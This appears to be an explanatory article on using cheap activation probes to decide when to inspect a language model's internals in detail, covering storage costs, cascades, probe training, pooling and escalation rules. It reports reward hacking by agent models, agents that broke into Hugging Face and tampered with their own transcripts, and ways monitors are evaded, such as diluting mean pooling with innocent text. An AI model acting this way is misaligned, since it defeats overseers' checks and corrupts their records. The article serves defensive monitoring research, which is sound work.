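# Using cheap probes to decide when to inspect a model's activations in detail

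## Why a model's activations cannot all be read in detail

Probe-triggered inspection is a proposed way of monitoring large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using the numbers they compute internally as well as the text they produce. A small classifier, the coarse probe, scores all of a model's traffic for one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A suspicious score triggers a closer examination with slower, more expensive methods. A widely used model produces far more internal data than anyone can afford to examine in detail, and nearly all of it comes from harmless conversations.

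### What a transformer computes for each token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and pass the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to choose the next token, and repeats the process.

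An activation is a vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Most work on probes uses activations from the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and, at any depth, is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) also uses "residual stream" for the vector at any depth. A copy taken after layer 20 therefore contains the combined output of the first 20 layers, though some of that output may have cancelled out, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain components remove what others added.

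Attention also makes each vector depend on all the preceding text. The word "key" gets different vectors in messages about pianos and encryption, so nobody can shrink the data by storing one vector per word.

Reading an activation means working out what it represents, and the raw numbers are little help. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, adjusting the model's weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single number in an activation has to mean anything on its own. Where researchers have found meaning, it tends to lie in directions, which are patterns across many of the numbers. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with an imaginary model of three neurons. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats might give [0.8, 0, 0.35], which then serves as a "cat direction". A new activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] points almost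 the same way (the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.99), while [0.1, 0.9, 0] does not (0.10).

Checking an activation for one known direction takes little compute. Identifying everything the activation represents is much harder, because many neurons write to the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that by the middle of a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Detailed inspection means any method that uses more compute than checking one direction to identify what activations represent or how they produced an output. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

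### How much data there is

An illustrative model with 60 layers and a residual stream 8,000 numbers wide, stored at 2 bytes per number, produces 60 × 8,000 × 2 = 960,000 bytes (0.96 MB) of activations per token, counting one vector per layer. A session of 100,000 tokens, which an AI agent working on a large codebase can easily reach, produces 96 GB. The text of that session, at roughly four characters a token, is about 400 KB, so the activations take up about 240,000 times as much space as the text.

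Smaller models have the same problem. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which at the same precision gives about 0.26 MB per token and 26 GB for the same session. These figures count only one vector per layer. Researchers who build detailed tools often also record the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, which roughly triples the total.

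Published storage figures support this. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders throughout two of Google's small open models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. For 8 billion tokens of text, the activations from one recording site in one layer of the larger model filled about 100 TiB of disk at 4 bytes per number. The activations from all sites and layers of both models took up about 17 PiB, or about 2.4 MB per token. Google DeepMind's successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data. The largest model it covers has 27 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of commercial systems.

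The interpretability company Goodfire recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* puts the activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens at about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. Activations exist only briefly in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, and copying them out while the model waits would slow it severely. Goodfire's engineers instead copied them to a spare region of GPU memory, and separate processes then moved them to disk. This way, an eight-GPU machine handled 14,000 tokens a second, and ten machines would process all 3 billion tokens in six hours.

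An operator can get around the storage problem by keeping only the text and running the model over it again later. Whether that saves money depends on how often sessions are revisited. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once, but they knew they would reuse theirs. A monitor might revisit only one session in a hundred. If storing a session costs a tenth as much as regenerating it, storing everything saves money only when more than a tenth of sessions are revisited. If it costs a hundredth as much, the break-even point falls to one in a hundred. Keeping only the text therefore makes sense when inspections are rare enough, provided the operator also keeps the exact version of the model.

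The computation is harder to avoid. A simple probe on one layer of the illustrative model needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a sparse autoencoder with a million features, the largest size in *Gemma Scope*, needs about 8 billion just to find which features are active. Methods that follow features from layer to layer scale even worse. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper that the computation, done naively, grows with the square of the number of layers. A person or another model then has to interpret the output.

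However, a partial reading of the activations, in terms people can follow, can take little enough compute to run on every input. *GateWatch* (2026) presents a serving system that streams selected sparse-autoencoder features from several layers to compact classifiers while the model runs. This works because the designers chose the features in advance, so it does not help when nobody knows yet which features matter.

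### A cheap test before an expensive one

Computer vision researchers had the same problem decades ago. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector that checked square windows of many sizes at every position in an image. The test set of 130 photographs produced 75,081,800 windows and contained 507 faces, or one for every 148,000 windows. Examining every window thoroughly would have wasted almost all of the effort.

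Viola and Jones instead used a cascade, a sequence of classifiers in which each stage needs more computation than the last and sees only what the previous one passes on. Their example of a good first stage makes only two checks, whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks and whether it is darker than the bridge of the nose. They lowered its threshold until it passed every face in their validation data. At that setting it also passed 40% of the windows without faces, far too many for a detector, but it was an excellent filter because it discarded more than half of the windows using about 60 processor instructions each. The complete detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but the average window needed only 10 of them. An image that took 0.7 seconds with a single classifier of 200 features took about 0.067 seconds with the cascade.

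Viola and Jones credit the idea of prescreening to an earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues, in which a fast, less accurate network picked out candidate regions for a slower one. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, they recommend cascades for problems where true cases are very rare, with every stage tuned to miss as few of them as possible.

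That tuning matters because a window rejected early in a cascade never reaches the better classifiers, so loosening the last stage cannot raise the detection rate above what the previous stages let through. Viola and Jones therefore treat the share of faces that the first filter loses as the key measure of the approach. They also found that later stages get harder examples than designers might expect from ordinary test data, because the non-faces that survive the early tests are the ones that look most like faces. The same should hold for a language model monitor. The harmless conversations that set off a probe for cyberattacks will include a lot of legitimate security work, and a second stage that does well on random traffic may do noticeably worse on those conversations.

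Monitoring a model differs from detecting faces because people who want forbidden help will rephrase a request until it gets through, whereas faces in photographs do not change in response to the detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) cites Viola and Jones as the precedent for its own cascade, and reports that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Results on a fixed test set are therefore weaker evidence for a monitor than they were for a face detector.

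### How to measure a detector

Suppose a company runs a probe over 100,000 sessions, 100 of which contain what the probe is meant to find. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All sessions | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are true, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that go on to the second stage. If every flagged case goes on, that is 1,089 out of 100,000, or about 1.09%.

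Because harmless sessions are so numerous, only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct, even though the false positive rate sounds small. The second stage exists to separate the correct flags from the false ones. The storage savings still look attractive. If all the sessions were as long as the 100,000-token example, their activations would fill 9.6 petabytes, while those of the flagged sessions would fill about 105 terabytes. However, the first stage misses 10 true cases, which no later stage will examine.

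A low base rate also changes what counts as a good false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 1%, the face detector would have raised about 750,000 false alarms on images containing 507 faces. At its most permissive published setting, it actually found 93.9% of the faces with 167 false detections, or one for every 450,000 windows.

Recall and the false positive rate both depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Papers on probes often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

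AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it can mislead about how well a probe works as a trigger. Suppose a probe scores 5% of harmless cases above every true case and the other 95% below every true case. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless cases, it catches no true cases. For a monitor that can escalate only one session in a hundred, the relevant measure is recall at that threshold.

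### What the second stage reads

Every stage of the face detector used the same pixels, but the second stage of a monitor for language models can use either the transcript or the activations.

In most published cascades, the second stage reads the transcript. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a probe that takes little compute, paired with a more capable expert that takes more, such as a larger language model used as a classifier. In the cascade Kramár and colleagues built, the probe settles the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, judges the text of the uncertain ones. Gemini serves here as a text reviewer, a language model that judges a transcript without seeing activations. Although the probe reads activations, neither stage examines in detail what they represent.

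Success with a text reviewer supports the claim that a probe can be used to select, with little compute, which transcripts deserve a careful reading. It doesn't establish that a probe can also be used to select where to inspect activations in detail, or that the inspection will find anything useful. Tests on harmful prompts provide little evidence for this, because a capable reader can find the harm in the text. To justify the much greater resources it takes, detailed inspection would have to help in cases where the text is not enough.

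A few systems do send activations to their second stage. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) is designed for diffusion language models, which refine a draft over many steps rather than writing one token after another. It scores every sample with a simple probe and passes the hard ones to a more complex probe. The second probe is still a classifier, so it outputs another score rather than a description of what the activations represent. No published system appears to use a probe to automatically start a full-resolution reading of the activations, and most of the evidence on two-stage monitoring so far concerns text.

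## How a coarse probe reads activations

The most common coarse probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. The probe is easy to run, but it takes more work to find good weights, choose a layer to read, and combine the scores of many tokens into one score for a whole exchange.

### From labelled examples to a score

Training the probe starts with two sets of text, one that has the property of interest and one that doesn't. Developers run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer.

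A probe will pick up on anything that separates its two sets of training examples, so the examples have to be chosen carefully. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the training examples. In their first attempt, particular words revealed which examples were high-stakes, so they had GPT-4o invent a range of situations first and then write queries for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated each query's stakes and its own confidence in that rating from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded queries with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They then used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove queries whose stakes could be predicted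 from words like "minor" or "trivial".

The finished probe still relied on some shortcuts. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

Given an activation x, a linear probe with weights w and bias b computes

s = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where d is the width of the residual stream. The logistic function then turns s into a number between 0 and 1:

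p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. However, p is often a poor estimate of the probability that a case is a true one. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe was imperfectly calibrated, and a probe trained on equal numbers of true and harmless cases will give values that are far too high for traffic in which one case in a thousand is true. How well a trigger works depends on how the scores rank cases and where the operator sets the threshold.

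Logistic regression is one way to find the weights. The training program starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a penalty, which is −log(p) for each true example and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one. A true example with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, whereas a harmless example with p = 0.9 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini with this penalty, went through the full training set 1,000 times, and saw little or no overfitting.

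Overfitting is still a risk when there are few examples. A linear probe with 8,000 weights can almost always separate 8,000 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data therefore means very little, and developers have to test a probe on examples it didn't train on.

The other common method is simpler. It subtracts the average activation over the harmless examples from the average over the true ones and uses the difference as w. This removes whatever all texts have in common, which would remain in an average over only texts about cats, like the "cat direction" from Astral Codex Ten.

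Suppose activations have three numbers. Code that cheats on a test averages [2.0, 1.5, 0.3], and honest code averages [2.0, 0.5, 0.7]. The difference is [0, 1.0, −0.4]. The first number is equally large for both kinds of code, perhaps because it reflects the programming language, so it cancels. The cheating average scores 1.38 along this direction and the honest average scores 0.22, so a bias of −0.80 puts zero halfway between them. A new activation of [1.9, 1.4, 0.2] then scores 1.4 − 0.08 − 0.80 = 0.52, which the logistic function turns into 0.63.

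The difference of means needs no repeated adjustment and cannot be tuned to fit arbitrary labels, but it ignores how much each number varies within a set. A number that differs between the averages gets full weight even if it varies widely from example to example, whereas logistic regression can learn to give it less weight.

Neither method can make up for poor labels. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing how GPT-4o labels high stakes. They checked a sample by hand and found substantial agreement between human labels and GPT-4o's. Results improved when they supplemented the synthetic training data with just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would operate. With more of these examples, the probe outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter model that judged the text.

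### Choosing a layer

A probe trained on one layer generally won't work on another, because each layer adds to the residual stream and changes what its directions represent. Developers usually train probes at several depths and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. McKenzie and colleagues did this with cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts, training on all but one, testing on the remaining part, and repeating until each part has served as the test. They chose layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. That is about the same relative depth as layer 23 in the illustrative 60-layer model. Kramár and colleagues also used a layer from the middle of their model.

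A common explanation for why middle layers work well is that early layers have done little to combine a word with its context, while the last layers increasingly serve to choose the next token. This is a rule of thumb, and the best depth can depend on the property being probed.

Suppose researchers train 60 probes on different layers and keep the one that scores best on a set of held-out examples. That score is partly due to luck, so it overstates how well the probe will do on new data. The same happens when they keep the best of several probes trained from different random starting points, which matter most for non-linear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained many copies of their probes from different starting points and found that they could pick copies that did better on both the validation and the test data. They didn't use the test data to choose, so at least some of the advantage was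 real.

### From token scores to one score for an exchange

A probe gives a score for every token, but an operator has to decide about a whole message or session. The rule for combining the scores, called pooling, can matter as much as the probe's weights.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, and the sixth and seventh are harmful. Each harmless token scores −2, each harmful token scores 4, and the monitor flags any text whose pooled score is above 0. In the table, s_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens. The last column is for a text of 1,000 tokens with the same two harmful tokens in the middle.

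| Pooling rule | Formula | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_n) / n | −0.80 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | largest s_j | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest mean of any 4 tokens in a row | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential moving average | largest E_j, where E_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 E_(j−1) and E₀ = 0 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| Attention-weighted | Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = e^(q · x_j) | 1.89 | −1.91 |
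| Last token | s_n | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The mean misses the harmful passage even in the ten-token text, because eight scores of −2 outweigh two scores of 4. With these scores, the mean rises above zero only if more than a third of the tokens are harmful. Anyone who knows this can hide a harmful request from the mean by surrounding it with enough innocent text, but the maximum stays at 4 however much is added.

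The exponential moving average is a compromise in which each new token counts for half of the running value, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. A single odd token therefore has limited influence, while a short run of suspicious ones raises the value quickly. In the example, the value is −1.94 after five harmless tokens, 1.03 after the first harmful token and 2.52 after the second. It then falls, but the rule keeps the peak of 2.52. Kramár and colleagues, following earlier work, trained an ordinary mean probe and applied the moving average only when scoring new text.

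An attention-weighted probe learns a second set of weights, the query vector q, that determines how much each token counts. If q · x is 2 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, as the table has it, each harmful token counts about 7.4 times as much as a harmless one. This is enough in the short text, but in the long one the 998 harmless tokens outweigh the two harmful ones. EleutherAI's *attention probes* describes a version with several such sets, called heads, each with an additional learned weight for a token's position.

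McKenzie and colleagues also tested a simpler variant, the softmax probe, which gives each token's score s_j the weight a_j = e^(s_j / φ). The result approaches the mean score as φ grows and the maximum as φ shrinks toward zero. They used φ = 5, which gives the ten-token text a score of 0.72.

A probe that learns which tokens matter can also weight the wrong ones. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe flagged a prompt about money laundering, in which "money" and "launder" had both high scores and high weights. In another prompt, "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. The researchers also found that the score could drop when a request for help with harassing people came after a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

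Taking the maximum score across tokens avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token message would then trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a 100,000-token session about 63% of the time. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the true rates would differ, but long sessions still need a higher threshold or a rule that requires several suspicious tokens close together.

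The best rule differed between experiments, apparently because they tested for different things. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with attention, softmax and mean pooling, which differed little from each other. Using only the last token worked poorly throughout. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, which favours rules that take every token into account. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the three best rules mainly on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been decisive.

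Kramár and colleagues were looking for cyberattack requests in inputs that could be very long, and there the averaging rules did badly. Attention probes also raised too many false alarms on long inputs. The researchers' MultiMax probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes the maximum over all tokens for each of several heads, and adds these maxima together:

S = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j),

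where y_j is the transformed activation of token j and v_h is the weight vector of head h. Another of their designs computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. They chose this one for their main comparison with language models. Such rules are useful partly because they let a probe train on short texts and still work on long ones, whereas training directly on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

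None of these rules requires storing the whole session. A mean needs a running total and a count, a maximum needs one number, and a moving average needs its current value and its peak. Even an attention probe can update its score as each token arrives, by keeping running totals for the score's numerator and denominator. Kramár and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this.

### What a probe costs

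On the illustrative model, a linear probe does 8,000 multiplications and about 8,000 additions per token, or about 16,000 operations. The forward pass, the model's normal computation for that token, takes about 9.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12 × 8,000² = 768 million weights, so 60 layers have about 46 billion, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward-pass count leaves out some work, including the comparison of each token with all earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

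The probe therefore adds about one operation for every 5.8 million that the model already does. Running 1,000 linear probes for 1,000 different properties would add less than 0.02%. More elaborate probes are still small by comparison:

| Probe | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, one layer | 16,000 | 1 in 5.8 million |
| Attention, ten heads, one layer | about 320,000 | 1 in 290,000 |
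| Linear, all 60 layers | 960,000 | 1 in 96,000 |
| Small neural network with 100 hidden units, one layer | about 1.6 million | 1 in 58,000 |

The published savings from using a probe depend on what it is compared with. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe uses about a millionth of the compute of medium-sized language models that judge the text. The illustrative model gives the same ratio, since a text reviewer with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as a linear probe. The ratio falls to 125,000 for a reviewer with 1 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes outperformed language-model classifiers at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

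These savings exist only because the monitored model has already computed the activations. If an operator keeps only the text and later wants to run a new probe on it, the model has to process the text again. A probe at layer 23 would need only the first 23 of the 60 layers, but that is still 38% of the forward pass, or about 35 billion operations per token instead of 16,000. Running a probe over an archive therefore takes about as much compute as other ways of rereading it.

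Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript had 2,000 tokens, together they would contain about 960 billion. Scoring all of these tokens with a linear probe as the model produced them would have taken as many operations as the illustrative model uses to process 167,000 tokens, which is less than two long coding sessions. Scoring them afterwards from the text would have taken as much computation as processing hundreds of billions of tokens.

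A probe that uses little compute can still miss many true cases. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on test data that differed considerably from its training data. But when they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless cases, it caught only about 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with about 55% for the best language model they tested. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions with 100 true cases, the probe would miss about 57 true cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Recall was much better when they let the probe flag 20 to 40% of harmless cases, but that is tolerable only if the second stage uses little enough compute to check them all.

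### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers. A non-linear probe can combine them in more complicated ways, usually with a small neural network. The simplest version computes

s = a · ReLU(A x),

where A is a grid of weights that mixes the activation into a set of new numbers, ReLU replaces every negative one with zero, and a weights what remains. Some probes instead add polynomial terms, and can do so only when a simpler score is inconclusive.

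The more computation a probe can do, the weaker its success is as evidence of what the model has computed. If a linear probe detects a property, the activations already contain it in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A neural network probe may instead have computed the property itself from other information in the activations.

Research on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, shows the difference. The researchers who first studied it trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Non-linear probes worked, but linear ones did not. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes did work if he trained them to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model represented pieces as "mine" and "theirs", and the non-linear probes had apparently been translating this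 into black and white.

A short calculation shows why a linear probe can't do that translation. Let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and 0 on White's. The piece is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe with score w₁m + w₂t + b would need a positive score in both of the cases where they're equal:

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and b > 0.

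It would also need a negative score in both of the cases where they differ:

w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. A neural network with two hidden units solves the problem by computing ReLU(m − t) + ReLU(t − m), which is 0 when m and t are equal and 1 when they differ.

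When the original researchers changed the board state that their non-linear probes had recovered, the model's moves changed too, so the probes had found something that the model used. The probes' accuracy alone would not have shown this.

Linear probes need the same scepticism, to a lesser degree. A direction can track something that only accompanies the property in the training data, as the word "emergency" did for high stakes, and a model can contain information that never affects its output. Researchers can test for these problems by changing the activation along the direction and watching whether behaviour changes, by trying the probe on different kinds of data, or by training the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well on the random copy, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model learned.

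An operator who only wants to know which sessions to escalate can mostly ignore whether a probe is linear and use whichever one catches more true cases. Kramár and colleagues put a small neural network inside their attention and MultiMax probes to improve detection. The distinction matters more if the second stage examines activations. A linear probe gives the inspector a specific direction at a specific layer, and its token scores show where in the session to look. A non-linear probe still identifies suspicious tokens, but there may be no single direction to follow up.

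A third option is to apply a linear classifier to the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than to the raw activation. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes of this kind that detect personal information for Rakuten's AI agents. It reports that they carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. McKenzie and colleagues avoided the approach because earlier research had found that sparse autoencoders don't reliably generalise to monitoring tasks.

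### A worked case: Goodfire's reward-hacking probe

Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by stealing the answer key, exploiting a bug or manipulating the grader. Developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, so a model becomes more likely to repeat a shortcut that earns the reward. Goodfire published its study of the problem on September 17, 2026.

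The researchers first measured how common reward hacking is. They ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three widely used benchmarks for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), depending on the model and benchmark.

These rates depend heavily on which behaviours are counted. The behaviour Goodfire describes includes recognising that a task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem. Copying a remembered solution breaks an instruction, but a model could reason about hidden tests and still write honest code. A narrower definition would presumably give lower rates.

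A probe is less useful for deciding which rollouts to inspect when reward hacking is common. If half of all rollouts contain reward hacking, even a perfect probe would send half of them for detailed inspection, and at 96% it would send nearly all of them. In training runs like these, the probe's score may be more useful by itself. Goodfire suggests using it to pause a run while a hack is in progress, or to find broken environments and impossible tasks so that developers can fix them before training continues.

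The researchers built the probe by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on simple synthetic code examples with and without reward hacking. This is about as inexpressive as a probe can be, so its success is better evidence about the model than the same result from a neural network probe.

The direction could still have been spurious, because the two sets of synthetic code might have differed in length, style or the presence of a particular function, and the difference of means would include any of these. The researchers therefore ran ordinary internet text through the model and looked at which passages activated the direction most strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast on speed tests rather than in general use. Another described a machine-learning system that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again, and cheated by hiding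 the information it needed in a nearly imperceptible signal. Goodfire associates the direction with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection.

Both passages are ordinary prose, which is good evidence that the direction isn't only about code. But both describe cheating by someone or something else. A direction that responds to the topic would score highly on them, and also when a model writes an honest essay about reward hacking or fixes a loophole in a test. The strongest activations also don't show what produces the middling scores, where a threshold usually has to go. The title's claim that models "know" they are reward hacking is therefore stronger than this check can support, although a direction that rises during actual hacking would be useful to a monitor either way.

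Goodfire's most important claim for monitoring is that its probes caught reward hacking that reviewers of the chain of thought missed. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, and a common way to monitor a model is to have a second language model read that text. Goodfire argues that this is slow and too expensive at scale, and that the text can omit what matters. It points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. It also cites conflicting research on how far a chain of thought can be trusted.

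A fair comparison between a probe and another monitor measures their recall at the same false positive rate and counts the true cases that each catches alone. Catching some cases that the other monitor misses isn't enough to show that the probe is better, because two imperfect detectors will nearly always differ in this way, and lowering a detector's threshold makes it catch more. The result also depends on how the researchers identified the true cases. If they relied on evidence in the transcript, a better text reviewer might have found the same cases. If they relied on the activations, the probe would be graded partly on labels drawn from the same data it reads. If the combined monitors catch cases that neither catches alone, that would be a good reason to use both, even if the probe were worse overall.

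Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the study's results, because it sells interpretability products and its work for Rakuten involved the same kind of monitor. Independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual, though this interest is no reason to dismiss the study.

Related work supports the basic finding. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trained sparse autoencoders on residual-stream activations and used linear classifiers on top of them to estimate reward hacking at each token as the model wrote. It covered several model families that had been fine-tuned (trained further on new data) to different degrees of misbehaviour.

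A smaller experiment suggests that probes are sometimes unnecessary. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems after planting a bug in the program that checked the answers. Linear probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. The model had learned only obvious hacks, and Goodfire's models were far larger and their tasks more varied, so the two results are compatible. A probe is most likely to improve on output checks when a hack leaves little trace in the output.

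Goodfire has since used probe scores to train models. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that its researchers gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers that the models were told not to open. Ordinary training produced models that opened the file almost every time. Using a probe to penalise cheating sharply reduced it, though so far only in models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest systems. This training makes the same probe harder to rely on as a monitor afterwards, because a low score could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it now cheats in ways that no longer activate the probe's direction.

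## How a probe's score triggers closer inspection

A probe outputs a score, and an operator needs a rule for deciding from that score whether to inspect. The operator also has to decide how much of the conversation to inspect and how to obtain activations that the GPUs may have overwritten moments after computing them.

### Two rules for escalating a case

A threshold rule escalates every case that scores above a fixed value. An operator might set that value by running the probe on harmless traffic and choosing the score that only 1% of it exceeds. The rule doesn't limit the number of escalations, so the rate rises if new users arrive whose ordinary work resembles what the probe detects.

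An uncertainty rule escalates the cases where the probe is least sure. McKenzie and colleagues ranked all cases by score and took the ones whose ranks lay nearest the median. With a budget of k%, these are the cases between percentiles 50 − k/2 and 50 + k/2, so a budget of 10% covers the 45th to the 55th. A language model then judged the text of each escalated case, and the final score was the average of the two stages' scores:

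s_final = ½ (s_probe + s_reviewer).

Cases that weren't escalated kept the probe's score. The researchers used the median rather than 0.5 because their probe tended to underestimate the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark where it was least certain. They also tried escalating the highest or lowest scores, and tried replacing the probe's score or keeping the larger of the two scores instead of averaging them. The median rule with averaging gave the most consistent results.

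This is largely because half the cases in each of their test sets were high-stakes. A reasonably good probe therefore puts most high-stakes cases in the upper half of the ranking and most low-stakes ones in the lower half. Its mistakes are concentrated around the middle, where a second assessment can reorder the most cases.

When true cases are rare, the boundary between true cases and harmless sessions is far from the middle of the ranking. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions with 100 true cases, a perfect probe would put the boundary at rank 100, while the median is at rank 50,000. Suppose the operator can inspect 1,089 sessions. The threshold rule inspects the top 1,089 and finds 90 true cases. The uncertainty rule inspects sessions ranked from about 49,456 to 50,544, nearly all of them plainly harmless. Even if the other 10 true cases were scattered evenly over the remaining ranks,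 this band would contain 0.11 of them on average. Inspecting more sessions barely helps, because the band doesn't reach the top 1,089 until k, the share of sessions inspected, is about 98%.

Averaging the probe's and reviewer's scores can cause true cases to be missed in such traffic. If the median probe score is 0.02, a session with that score can average at most 0.51, even when the reviewer is certain that it is a true case. An operator who acts only on averages above 0.6 would never act on such a session. Averaging also requires the second stage to produce a score on a comparable scale, but many tools for detailed inspection produce a list of features or a written description instead.

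In a LessWrong summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues note that the approach tolerates many false positives from the probe as long as most of them fall in the uncertain region. When the target events are rare, the false positives fall in the top 1% of scores, far outside that region. The researchers would not recommend the median rule for a deployed system, where the reason to flag a high-stakes conversation would be to examine it further. The gains they measured (covered in a later section) are therefore evidence that two stages can complement each other, but they don't show much about which cases a live monitor should escalate.

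Escalating doubtful cases still makes sense if the operator measures doubt by the chance that a case is true. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged sessions are true cases, so nearly all the doubtful cases score above the threshold. The two rules then choose almost the same sessions, differing mainly at the very top, where a few scores may be high enough for the operator to act on without an inspection.

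### Polynomial classifiers that stop early

A single probe can also do more computation only when its first answer is unclear. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues call their version a truncated polynomial classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025). Kramár and colleagues describe it as a cascade built entirely from activation probes and list it among the recent successors of Viola and Jones's face detector.

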